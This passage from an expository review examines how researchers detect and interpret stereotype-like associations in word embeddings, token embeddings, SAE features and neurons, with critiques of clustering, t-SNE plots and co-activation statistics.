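Swinger and colleagues recruited crowd workers in the United States to find out whether the associations resemble stereotypes that people recognise. They avoided the obvious method of showing someone a group of names with three words and asking if the link is a stereotype, because people can justify almost any pairing once they have seen it, even one between a group and the colour red.

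They gave the workers a matching task instead. For each of the 12 highest-scoring categories in each embedding, at least 18 workers saw all the significant word triples and all the corresponding name groups, each represented by five names. The workers matched the words to the groups that society would stereotypically associate with them, regardless of their own beliefs. A bonus for agreeing with most other workers encouraged them to report widely held stereotypes. In one case, workers matched "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman" to one of eight groups, four of which were mostly female. They most often chose the group with Janice and Jeanette, which the algorithm had also matched to those words.

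Pilot studies showed that many workers didn't know the names, so the researchers set an entrance test. Candidates had to assign 36 names, three from each group, to the 12 groups. Only the 37% who got more than half right went on to the main task. Another 13 to 15 workers rated how politically incorrect each association was, but only where the crowd had agreed with the algorithm.

| Embedding | Significant associations | Crowd's top choice agreed | Rated offensive |
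|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | 442 | 48% | 24% |

Workers chose from about eight groups on average, so guessing would have produced agreement roughly one time in eight. Agreement was far higher than that, even for GloVe. But a matched association isn't necessarily a stereotype, because a worker can match "kosher" with Yael and Moses just by knowing something about Jewish culture. The percentages also cover only the top 12 categories, and weaker associations might have been harder to recognise.

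### Associations that remain without names

A company might hope to prevent discrimination by deleting names from its data before using an embedding. But words that go with the same names often go with each other as well. In the word2vec vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". Swinger and colleagues call this a potential indirect bias, and test for it by comparing differences:

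(hostess − cab driver)·(volleyball − cornerback) > 0

In the actual test, each term is the average of the three words the algorithm picked for a group in a category. The result was positive for 99% of 2,713 combinations in word2vec, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe. If the differences were unrelated, about half would be positive. The comparison is a little unfair because the algorithm had already selected both pairs for leaning towards the same two groups of names, which makes a positive result more likely. Even so, other software could pick up the links. Microsoft gives the example of a program that matches résumés to jobs, which could discriminate by race or gender through the sports applicants played at school.

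Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found similar clustering by gender, even after using Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to remove the gender direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition, and ran k-means with two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings with 99.9% accuracy before the correction and 92.5% after it. After the correction, "nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

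Names may be an important source of such links. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the clustering test on professions, using embeddings that take context into account. It reports that masking stereotypically male and female names reduced the grouping by gender slightly more than removing gendered words did. Neither method fully separated the professions from gender.

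### What a list of names leaves out

Swinger and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need a list of social groups, but it can only find groups whose names differ. Even with many more than 12 clusters, no group of first names corresponded to Asian Americans, probably because many Asian American parents choose names that are common among other Americans. When the researchers ran the algorithm on surnames from the 2010 census, a largely Asian group appeared immediately, with Yu, Tamashiro, Heng, Feng and Nakamura as its central names. The food words associated with this group were "noodles", "dumplings" and "soy sauce". The method could also miss bias against non-binary people, or against any small minority without distinctive names.

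Some groups of surnames were also linked to landscapes. One group that included Murphy, Nagle and Igoe was associated with "pubs", "racecourse" and "western suburbs". Another that included Moser, Persson and Pagel was associated with "walleye", "lakes" and "aquarium". The walleye is a North American lake fish, and many German and Scandinavian immigrants settled around the Great Lakes, which may fully explain this link.

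The clusters also depend on how names are weighted. The main analysis included each name once, however many people have it. When Swinger and colleagues instead drew names in proportion to the population, the clusters became less diverse and mostly split by gender and age, and an entire cluster could consist of people called Michael. Someone who saw only that version might conclude that the embedding contained little information about ethnicity.

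### Clusters in a transformer's token embeddings

Word2vec and GloVe produce only static embeddings, so any meaning they capture must be in those vectors. A transformer has millions of other parameters for computing what a word means in context, so its fixed starting vectors could in principle be little more than placeholders. This would resemble meaning eliminativism, the view in philosophy of language that people understand sentences without a stored meaning for each word.

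To test this possibility, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, used k-means to sort the starting vectors of all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. They inspected each cluster by hand and set aside 74 as uninteresting, mostly because these contained symbols, fragments of words or only a handful of tokens. They listed 67 others, about a third of the total and just over half of the remainder, as the clearer examples of clusters united by meaning. The rest were harder to classify by topic, and many clusters followed spelling or grammar, such as capital letters or the ending "-ing".

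The vectors clearly carry some information about meaning, since some clusters grouped related words, such as body parts, clothing, cities, surnames and words of praise. One cluster, labelled "Geographic terms", had "river", "coastal", "beach", "rainfall" and "lake" at its centre.

Grindrod and Grindrod found it hard to separate a word's meaning from knowledge about the world. Words like "fantastic" and "amazing" form a cluster because they express approval, which is part of what they mean. Another cluster contains "Trump", "Obama", "Putin" and "Clinton". These people are all politicians, but that is arguably a fact about the world rather than part of what their names mean. The same difficulty arises for a cluster around "Muslim", "Syria" and "Pakistan", which the researchers labelled "Islam and Islamic countries".

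Labelling clusters by hand is subjective, so the study also compared them with published human ratings of words. A cluster counted as unusual if its distribution of ratings was less likely than those of nearly all of 100,000 random sets of the same size. Sixty clusters were unusual in how concrete their words were, 36 in the age at which people learn them, 27 in how pleasant they were, nine in how closely their form resembles their meaning, and six in how taboo they were. Two of the six taboo results can be ignored because they came from clusters with only one rated word each. An unusual cluster is also not necessarily about the rated property, since one of the taboo clusters consists of medical terms.

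K-means can hide a secondary association because it puts every token in exactly one cluster. For example, "terrorism" was in a cluster of negative events rather than the one with "Muslim". This does not show that the two vectors are unrelated, because "terrorism" could be closer to "Muslim" than to most other words and still be closest to the centre of another cluster.

### How many clusters?

RoBERTa's vocabulary has no correct number of clusters. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) show how much the choice of number matters. They clustered the output embeddings of the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, the vectors it uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. They used five values of k, the number of clusters, to make sure that their conclusions didn't depend on one setting.

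| Clusters (k) | Label | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stems of words | analys, synth, correl |
| 50 | Three-digit numbers | 199, 128, 255 |
| 1,000 | Economic terminology | capitalism, shortages, recession |
| 5,000 | Bees | bee, bees, honey |
| 5,000 | Supernatural entities | ghost, devil, vampire |

With ten clusters, the examples reflect how the model splits up text. A cluster as narrow as bees and honey appears only in the list for 5,000 clusters. An observer who used only a few clusters might therefore conclude that the model groups tokens by form, and miss the topics and cultural themes that a finer clustering would show in the same vectors.

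The choice of tokens has a similar effect. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) also clusters RoBERTa's token embeddings, but first removes word fragments, special symbols and tokens without frequency data. It sorts the remaining 30,932 tokens into 40 clusters, which therefore exclude the symbols and fragments that filled 59 of Grindrod and Grindrod's 200 clusters.

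When Grindrod and Grindrod clustered RoBERTa's full vocabulary, first names were grouped together as first names. One cluster contains "Michael", "John", "Emily" and "David", and a second contains "John" and "Michael" again, because the model has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. Gender, age and ethnicity become the main basis for grouping only when all the items are names, as they were in the clustering by Swinger and colleagues.

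The invented cluster of "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather" could appear with one list and value of k but not with another. Because k-means starts from randomly chosen centres, the cluster may also come and go between runs with the same settings. Before interpreting such a cluster, a researcher should check that it still appears when the list, k and the starting centres change.

### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

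Most readers see clusters as islands of coloured dots on a page. A popular method for drawing these plots is t-SNE. It first turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities, which express how likely each point is to be a neighbour of another:

p(j given i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2s²) / (sum over all other points k of exp(−d(i,k)² / 2s²))

Here d(i,j) is the distance between points i and j, and s sets the size of the neighbourhood around i. The method then places the points on the page so that their neighbour probabilities there, calculated with a slightly different formula, match the original ones as closely as possible.

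Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same number to every squared distance in this formula changes neither the probabilities nor the plot. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels out.

Suppose data has two clusters, with points 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart across clusters. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance to the rest of its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. Here it is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to √101 and √109, or about 10.05 and 10.44, and lowers the score to 0.04. The points are now almost equally far from one another, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same two groups. Bergam and colleagues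 proved that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation.

Adding a few points can have the opposite effect. In a test with RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, adding 220 artificial points chosen to disrupt the t-SNE plot could halve the articles' silhouette score in the plot. Adding 1,100 outliers far from the articles did not damage the clusters, because t-SNE drew the outliers as part of the existing groups. A word unlike all the others may therefore look like an ordinary member of a cluster. UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, had some of the same problems in preliminary tests.

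Distances between individual words are no more reliable. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that when many points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, any method that maps them to two dimensions must place nearly all of them very close to some point that was originally far away. Two words can therefore be next to each other in a plot without having similar vectors.

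Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates clusters that are well separated in the original data, but separate clusters in a plot don't prove that the original data was well separated. Gonen and Goldberg published t-SNE plots in which male-leaning and female-leaning words form two clouds even after the correction for gender. They also ran k-means and reported how well its clusters matched the words' original leanings, so their conclusion doesn't depend on how the plots look. The plots also show only the 1,000 most strongly gendered words out of a vocabulary of more than 26,000 and leave out all the words in between, a limitation that a different plotting method wouldn't fix.

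## How are concepts that activate together found inside a network?

Static vectors are the same in every text, so researchers can only group them by similarity. Activations change with the input, so researchers can also group neurons or features that are active at the same time. A feature for Scottish first names and a feature for glens could point in quite different directions and still be active in the same passages.

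### Three uses of one word

Researchers use "co-activation" for three different findings. In the invented cluster of "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather", they would look like this:

- A single neuron is active on both "Fiona" and "glen", perhaps in texts that have nothing else in common.
- Two features, one for Scottish first names and one for glens, are often active in the same passage.
- Two separate prompts, "This is Fiona" and "This is a glen", activate some of the same features.

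Strictly speaking, only the features for names and glens co-activate, if they occur together more often than expected by chance. The different concepts that activate a polysemantic neuron may never appear in the same text. The two prompts may share features only because both begin with "This is".

### Counting joint activity

Suppose that a researcher runs 1,000 passages through a model and records whether each of the two features is active anywhere in each passage.

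| | Glen feature active | Glen feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names feature active | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Names feature inactive | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

If the features were independent, they would both be active in about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2 passages, but they are both active in 20.

The Jaccard index divides the passages in which both features are active by the passages in which at least one is. Here it is 20/70, or about 0.29. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

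phi = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(product of the four row and column totals)

The phi coefficient for these counts is (20×930 − 30×20) / √(50×950×40×960), or about 0.42. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that are always active in the same passages.

The next table compares the invented pair with an equally common independent pair on five measures. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tried these measures on real features in *The Geometry of Concepts*.

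| Measure | What it divides | Invented pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | both / at least one | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Dice coefficient | twice both / sum of the two totals | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Overlap coefficient | both / total of the rarer feature | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Simple matching | passages where they agree / all passages | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Phi coefficient | see above | 0.42 | 0.00 |

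Simple matching hardly distinguishes the two pairs, because it counts the hundreds of passages in which neither feature is active as agreement. The Jaccard index tends to be higher for common features, even when they are independent. Two independent features that are each active in 500 of 1,000 passages would share 250 by chance and score 250/750, or 0.33, which is higher than the Scottish pair's score. Only phi corrects for how common the features are.

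### When the topic explains the link

The features for names and glens could have a phi of 0.42 without being directly connected, because both could be active more often in passages about Scotland. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 passages are about Scotland, each feature is active in 28 of those 40, and all 20 joint cases are among them. If the features were independent within these passages, both would be active in 40 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6 of them, close to the observed 20. Phi within these passages is only 0.05. In the other 960 passages, the features are active 22 and 12 times and never together, and about 0.3 joint cases would be expected by chance.

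Among passages about Scotland, the presence of a Scottish name barely helps predict whether a passage also mentions a glen. The Jaccard index would not show this, because it rises to 20/36, or 0.56, among these passages.

The model may still associate both concepts with Scotland, and that could affect what it writes. But the counts are not evidence that a name like Fiona activates the concept of glens in a passage about something else. This check needs topic labels from an independent source, such as the section of a newspaper. If researchers label passages as Scottish because they mention Fiona or a glen, the labels already contain the link being tested.

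### Groups of features in whole documents

Li and colleagues looked for groups among about 16,000 SAE features from the middle of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text and code, through the model and divided each document into blocks of 256 tokens. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block.

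The researchers scored every pair of features and used the scores for spectral clustering. This method treats the features as a network with stronger and weaker links, and uses the main eigenvectors of the table of links to divide the network where the links are weak. When the researchers asked for two groups, they got one of features active mainly on code and mathematics and another of features active mainly on English prose. When they asked for three, the method mostly split the prose features between short messages and dialogue and scientific papers.

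The clustering did not use the features' directions, so Li and colleagues could test whether features that are active together also have similar directions. They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well the two sets of groups agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got by shuffling the labels of the cosine clusters. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction alone and tested it on features it had not seen. It scored 74 standard deviations above what they got with random directions. Of the five measures, phi gave the closest match between joint activity and direction.

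These very large numbers show that the relation is real but not that it is strong, because with thousands of features even a modest relation would be far from chance. Li and colleagues write that they have not explained why the structure forms.

The groups they found correspond to kinds of document, partly because the method uses blocks of 256 tokens, so "Fiona" and "glen" can be a long paragraph apart and still fall in the same block. A finer clustering might well produce a Scottish group, but that group could consist of whatever tends to appear in travel writing about Scotland.

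### Groups of features on single tokens

In a 2024 project, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used a much stricter rule, counting two features as co-occurring only if both were active on the same token. Under this rule, a story about Fiona in a glen counts only if the glen feature is active on her name or the names feature is active on the word "glen".

They studied GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. For each SAE, they built a graph linking every pair of features, with the pair's Jaccard index as the strength of the link. They then removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 features. This left many features on their own, and they treated the remaining groups as clusters. In Gemma-2-2b, they first had to exclude special tokens such as the marker that opens each text, because so many features were active on that marker that it dominated the graph.

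Many pairs of features occurred together much less often than they would if they were independent, and some occurred together more often. The pairs that occurred together more often became less common as the dictionary of features grew. Clarke and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 768 to 49,152 features on GPT-2 small and found that clusters of co-occurring features shrank as the number of features rose. A cluster therefore depends on the SAE as well as the language model, and even a second SAE of the same size may learn partly different features.

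One cluster from GPT-2 small contains eight features that all seem to be about days of the week. Seven are each active on a single day. In combination with the others, the eighth marks tokens that have no space before the word, though it looks like a second Tuesday feature when examined alone. It is also the hub of the graph, so the features for Monday and Friday can end up in the same cluster without being active on the same token, because each is active on some of the same tokens as the hub.

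This cluster therefore holds together partly because of a formatting detail. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British versus American spelling and for the difference between "German" and "Germans". A researcher who found a cluster of nationality words might look for a cultural explanation even though the hub only marks the plural.

A concept can also be missing from a cluster for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In Gemma-2-2b, one cluster covers the number words from "two" to "ten" but not "one". When Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to detect number words from "one" to "ten", the SAE feature for "one" was the closest to the probe in direction. That feature was absent from the cluster because it rarely occurred with the others.

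Co-activation helps researchers rule out connections between features. A feature can act on another only in a context where both are active, so a large weight between two features that are never active in the same context has no practical effect. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* found many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku across millions of tokens, according to Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. But joint activity doesn't show that one feature influences the other. Researchers have to test that by intervening on the model.

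### Prompts about religion and violence

*Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (Simbeck and Mahran, 2025) compared features across separate prompts. Simbeck and Mahran chose 12 or 13 keywords for each of five religions and put each in a short sentence, such as "This is the Quran" or "This is a church". They did the same with 12 violence-related words, such as "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre". For each sentence, they took the 20 most active SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for open models. They counted how many features each religion shared with the violence prompts.

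To compare models, they calculated a Violence Association Index by dividing each count by the average for the five religions and multiplying by 100. A value above 100 means that a religion shares more features with the violence prompts than the five religions do on average in that model.

| Model | Features shared: Islam | Features shared: each other religion | Index for Islam | Distinct features for all religions |
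|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 45 | 36–37 | 117 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 22 | 17 | 122 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9b-IT | 28 | 24–27 | 110 | 117 |
| GPT-2 small | 42 | 35–38 | 113 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10–11 | 109 | 43 |

Islam has the highest index in all five models, but the raw counts are often very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, Islam's index of 109 corresponds to 12 shared features, compared with 11 each for Christianity, Judaism and Buddhism, and 10 for Hinduism.

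The row for Gemma-2-9b is inconsistent. According to the paper, the religious prompts activated 18 distinct features in total, so the Islamic prompts cannot share 22 features with anything. At least one of the two counts must come from a different procedure than the one described in the text. The same row has the highest index in the study.

Simbeck and Mahran report no significance test and no control with neutral words. They used the same sentence frame throughout and expected its background noise to average out. But the frame itself can activate features, and those would count as shared between a religion and violence. In Gemma-2-2b, Christianity shares 37 features with the violence prompts, although all the religious prompts together activated only 51. It seems unlikely that so many of the features active on "This is a church" are related to violence.

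Dividing by the average does not remove this background. Suppose that 10 of each religion's shared features in Llama-3.1-8B are also active on "This is a spoon". Without them, Islam would have two shared features, Hinduism none and the others one each. The index for Islam would rise from 109 to 200, although Islam would have only one feature more than the average. Neutral prompts would show how large the background is. A permutation test could then randomly divide the religious keywords into five lists many times and count how often one list leads by as much as Islam does.

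Islam came first in all five models, which is the best evidence for a real difference. This would happen by chance once in 3,125 times if the results were independent and each religion were equally likely to lead. But the results are not independent, because three of the models are versions of Gemma 2 and all five received the same keywords. An unrepresentative keyword could raise the count for Islam in every model.

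Simbeck and Mahran also collected the texts that most strongly activate the features for each religion and searched them for 12 crime-related words. Islam had the highest share of matching texts in the three Gemma models. In Gemma-2-9b-IT, its share was 3.46%, compared with 2.12% to 2.65% for the other religions. Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2 small (7.13%, compared with 6.88% for Islam) and in Llama-3.1-8B (4.44%, compared with 3.23% for Islam). Islam was also just behind Buddhism in Llama-3.1-8B.

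Simbeck and Mahran suggest that the results for Hinduism reflect texts about regional political conflict. But in Llama-3.1-8B, Hinduism shared the fewest features with the violence prompts, so the two measures contradict each other. The search words are a likely source of error, because "attack", "radical" and "shooting" also appear in reports about football, chemistry and photography.

A similar search for place names linked Hinduism and Buddhism to Asia and Islam to the Middle East, which roughly matches where their followers live. Europe and North America were mentioned most often overall. The method itself produced part of the link between Islam and the Middle East, because "mecca" is both an Islamic prompt and a search word for the region. The texts for a feature that detects the word "Mecca" would count as Middle Eastern even if the model encoded nothing else about the city.

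Such controls matter because SAEs and probes can produce plausible explanations even of networks whose weights are random, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to a similar false result from 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain activity because they had deliberately not corrected for testing many locations at once. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative and stating how uncertain it is. For the religion study, an obvious alternative is that the shared features come from the sentence frame.

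### Neurons that respond to a region

The best-known examples of a social association in a single neuron come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In 2021, OpenAI researchers described neurons in CLIP by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly and by generating artificial images to activate it as much as possible. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

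Other neurons responded to geographical regions. OpenAI reported that a "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism and that an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America. Another neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI described such associations as potentially harmful and expected them to remain when others built on the model.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly give an incomplete picture of what it responds to. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) labelled more than 1,500 images to plot how the mix of content changes with activation strength. They found that some neurons respond to different things at medium and high strength. A neuron's label therefore depends on which part of its activation range a researcher examines.

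The lack of a neuron for a concept also doesn't show that the network hasn't learned the concept. CLIP could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. OpenAI suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated pattern.

OpenAI showed for one neuron that a shared response can affect the output. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the text "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making that neuron fire. The announcement describes no comparable demonstration for the Middle East neuron, so it does not establish whether that neuron's link to terrorism changes how CLIP classifies, for example, a photograph of a street in Amman.

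### A model trained on 37 novels

In *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), Mahran and Simbeck traced associations in a model whose training text they knew completely. They trained a small language model from scratch on 37 novels (about 7.6 million tokens) by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontë sisters. They then trained an SAE on each of the model's eight layers.

To label the features, they wrote 665 short prompts and marked each with one or more of 11 concepts, such as marriage, wealth, love and duty. They kept features that were strongly active on at least 5 and at most 150 prompts. For every feature and concept they calculated

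ΔP = (share of prompts with the concept that activate the feature) − (share of prompts without it that do)

A feature that is active on half of the marriage prompts and a fifth of the others has a ΔP of 0.3 for marriage, the difference between the two rates. Each feature's concepts with a positive ΔP were then ranked by average precision, which is 1 if every prompt with the concept activates the feature more strongly than any prompt without it. The top concept became the feature's primary label, and the second became a secondary label if its score was high enough. One feature in layer 7 had an average precision of 0.67 for "male" and about 0.25 for "family".

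A feature with two labels links two concepts, and Mahran and Simbeck drew these links as a graph for each layer. Gender, family and marriage were connected throughout the model. In the last layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society, but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck think this matches the novels well, since characters in them often marry for money and security.

The graph partly reflects how the prompts were labelled. For example, "his wife" is labelled as marriage, female and male, so a feature that only detects the word "wife" would connect marriage with gender. To correct for this, one could compare each link with the number of prompts that carry both labels.

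The weak link between love and marriage is also hard to interpret, because few features had love as their main concept and those few were not very selective. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that other concepts or prompts could have given different results. They support their interpretation with scenes from the novels and with literary scholarship. Since they had the whole training text, they could also have counted how often words for love and for marriage appear together.

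### How often does one neuron mix unrelated concepts?

If a neuron responds to both the Middle East and terrorism, the model may not treat them as related. Under the theory of superposition, concepts that rarely occur together are convenient to combine in one neuron because they seldom interfere with each other. The two concepts could therefore share a neuron for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

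The standard example of a neuron that responds to several things is one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study, a view that helped make SAEs popular. However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for such a neuron.

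In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the explanation is mostly wrong. Cammarata examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

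On this account, neurons acquire extra meanings by starting to respond to things related to what they already detect. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. A neuron for Donald Trump responded weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars detected a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the researcher's post little more than a hunch.

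If Cammarata is right, sharing a neuron is much better evidence of a learned association than superposition would suggest. The association could still be based on spelling or shape. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of another Qwen model, describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role for tornadoes. Tornadoes do occur in Colorado, but "Colorado" and "tornado" also both end in "ado", so we can't tell from the pairing alone which link the model learned.

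Tigges and colleagues traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

Later in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older observation that neurons are often active on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can make the same contribution in very different texts.

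One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron was adding the name "John". Someone who saw only the inputs might instead think that the model associates Christianity with hacking. An automatic description based on when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

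A model can be hard to interpret even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if one of those neurons clearly links a place with a stereotype, it is only one of thousands that contribute to the prediction.

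## When does a cluster count as a stereotype?

An algorithm can return a list of words, neurons or features, but a person has to decide whether to call it a stereotype. People disagree partly because they use the list for different purposes. A historian may want to know how people wrote, while a company may want to know whether its product will treat customers unfairly.

### A record, a risk or ordinary knowledge

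Sociologists have made the best case for treating associations as a record of how a culture writes. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) averaged the differences between pairs of opposites, such as rich − poor, to get a direction for wealth, and did the same for gender and race. They then asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items from 0 to 100, for example on how working-class or upper-class a steak is. In the Google News vectors, words' positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.88 for gender, 0.75 for race and 0.58 for class. In vectors trained on phrases from Google Books, the correlation for race was only 0.27, perhaps because books so often use "black" and "white" just as colours.

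On this view, an embedding contains harmful stereotypes because the culture does, and "de-biasing" it would destroy the evidence of them. The culture's associations can also differ from the facts. In American books of the early twentieth century, words for wealth were associated with femininity, although men earned and owned more. "Perfume" and "jewels" were among the nouns most associated with wealth, and Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that rich men displayed their money through their wives and daughters.

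*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tracks such associations decade by decade. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, but "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. In the *New York Times*, words about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. Reporting on the attacks could produce that change even if no reporter believed anything about Muslims in general.

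People who see an association as a risk care less about where it came from. In *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, Caliskan and Lewis give the example of translation software that turns a gender-neutral sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". This is wrong for every male nurse, even if the vectors accurately reflect the workforce. Caliskan and Lewis also raise the possibility that people pick up stereotypes from word patterns alone. If so, text written by a biased model could pass the bias on to its readers, though they note that few studies have tested this directly.

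Other associations are ordinary knowledge. Word vectors can complete "kwanza is to Angola as rial is to Iran", and a model that didn't link currencies or languages to their countries would be less useful without being any fairer. But even a correct link can mislead when someone applies it to a person. Portuguese is the language of Portugal, yet most of its speakers live in Brazil, so a model that assumed a Portuguese speaker was from Portugal would usually be wrong.

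The same link can be a record, a risk and a fact, so deciding whether it is also a stereotype requires more specific questions.

### Five questions for the Inverness cluster

A stereotype is about people, so a link that concerns only places or things does not count. The definition in *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) also requires a stereotype to be widely held. In the invented cluster of "Inverness", "Fiona", "glen" and "heather", the first criterion rules out the link between "Inverness" and "glen". Only "Fiona" clearly refers to people, so the possible stereotype is something like "women called Fiona are Highlanders".

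It also matters which people the cluster describes. *Critical Perspectives* (2023) summarises common faults in stereotype tests that Blodgett and colleagues listed in 2021. One is that the group in the test doesn't match the group in the stereotype, as when a test mentions Ethiopia but the stereotype is about Africa in general. The label "Scottish" would instead be too broad here, because the cluster is about the Highlands and most Scots live in the Lowlands.

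One test for a stereotype is whether the link exceeds the real frequency. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, quote the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1954 defined a stereotype as an exaggerated belief about a category. Testing for exaggeration requires comparing the association with the facts, but a cosine or distance is not on the same scale as a percentage.

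Garg and colleagues solved this problem for occupations with regression. They fitted a line that predicts a job's gender association in the vectors from the percentage of women in the job. A job's residual, its distance from the line, shows how much more female or male the association is than the workforce would suggest. They then fitted a second line to predict the ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. The two sets of residuals had a correlation of 0.81, so the jobs that were more female in the vectors than the workforce would suggest were mostly the ones that people also stereotyped as female.

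In separate regressions, the crowd ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the vectors and the workforce percentages for 45%. In a 2017 draft of the study, Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, and only the crowd ratings remained significant. This is good evidence that the vectors contain stereotypes as well as facts about employment. The correlation of 0.81 may be somewhat inflated, though, because both sets of residuals depend on the same census figures. If those figures misstate the gender balance that writers and raters have in mind for a job, both residuals will err in the same direction.

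For "Fiona", a researcher could take several hundred names, plot each name's closeness to Highland words against the share of its bearers who live in the Highlands, and check whether Fiona lies above the fitted line. A name on the line could still be part of a stereotype, since some stereotypes are true on average, but showing this would require other evidence.

Researchers disagree on whether an association must carry a judgement to count as a stereotype. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023) reports that some studies define stereotypes as commonly held beliefs and others as negative beliefs, which makes their results hard to compare. The broader definition seems better, since stereotypes can be flattering.

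A model can strongly associate a speech style with speakers of a particular ethnicity and age without consistently rating those speakers worse. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings of the street variety and standard Dutch differed by about 50 points on ethnicity and 23 on age, but by only about 6 points on general evaluation, a difference that was not significant.

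"Glen" and "heather" are neutral words that don't describe a person's character. The case for a stereotype would be much stronger if the cluster included "stingy" or "hardy".

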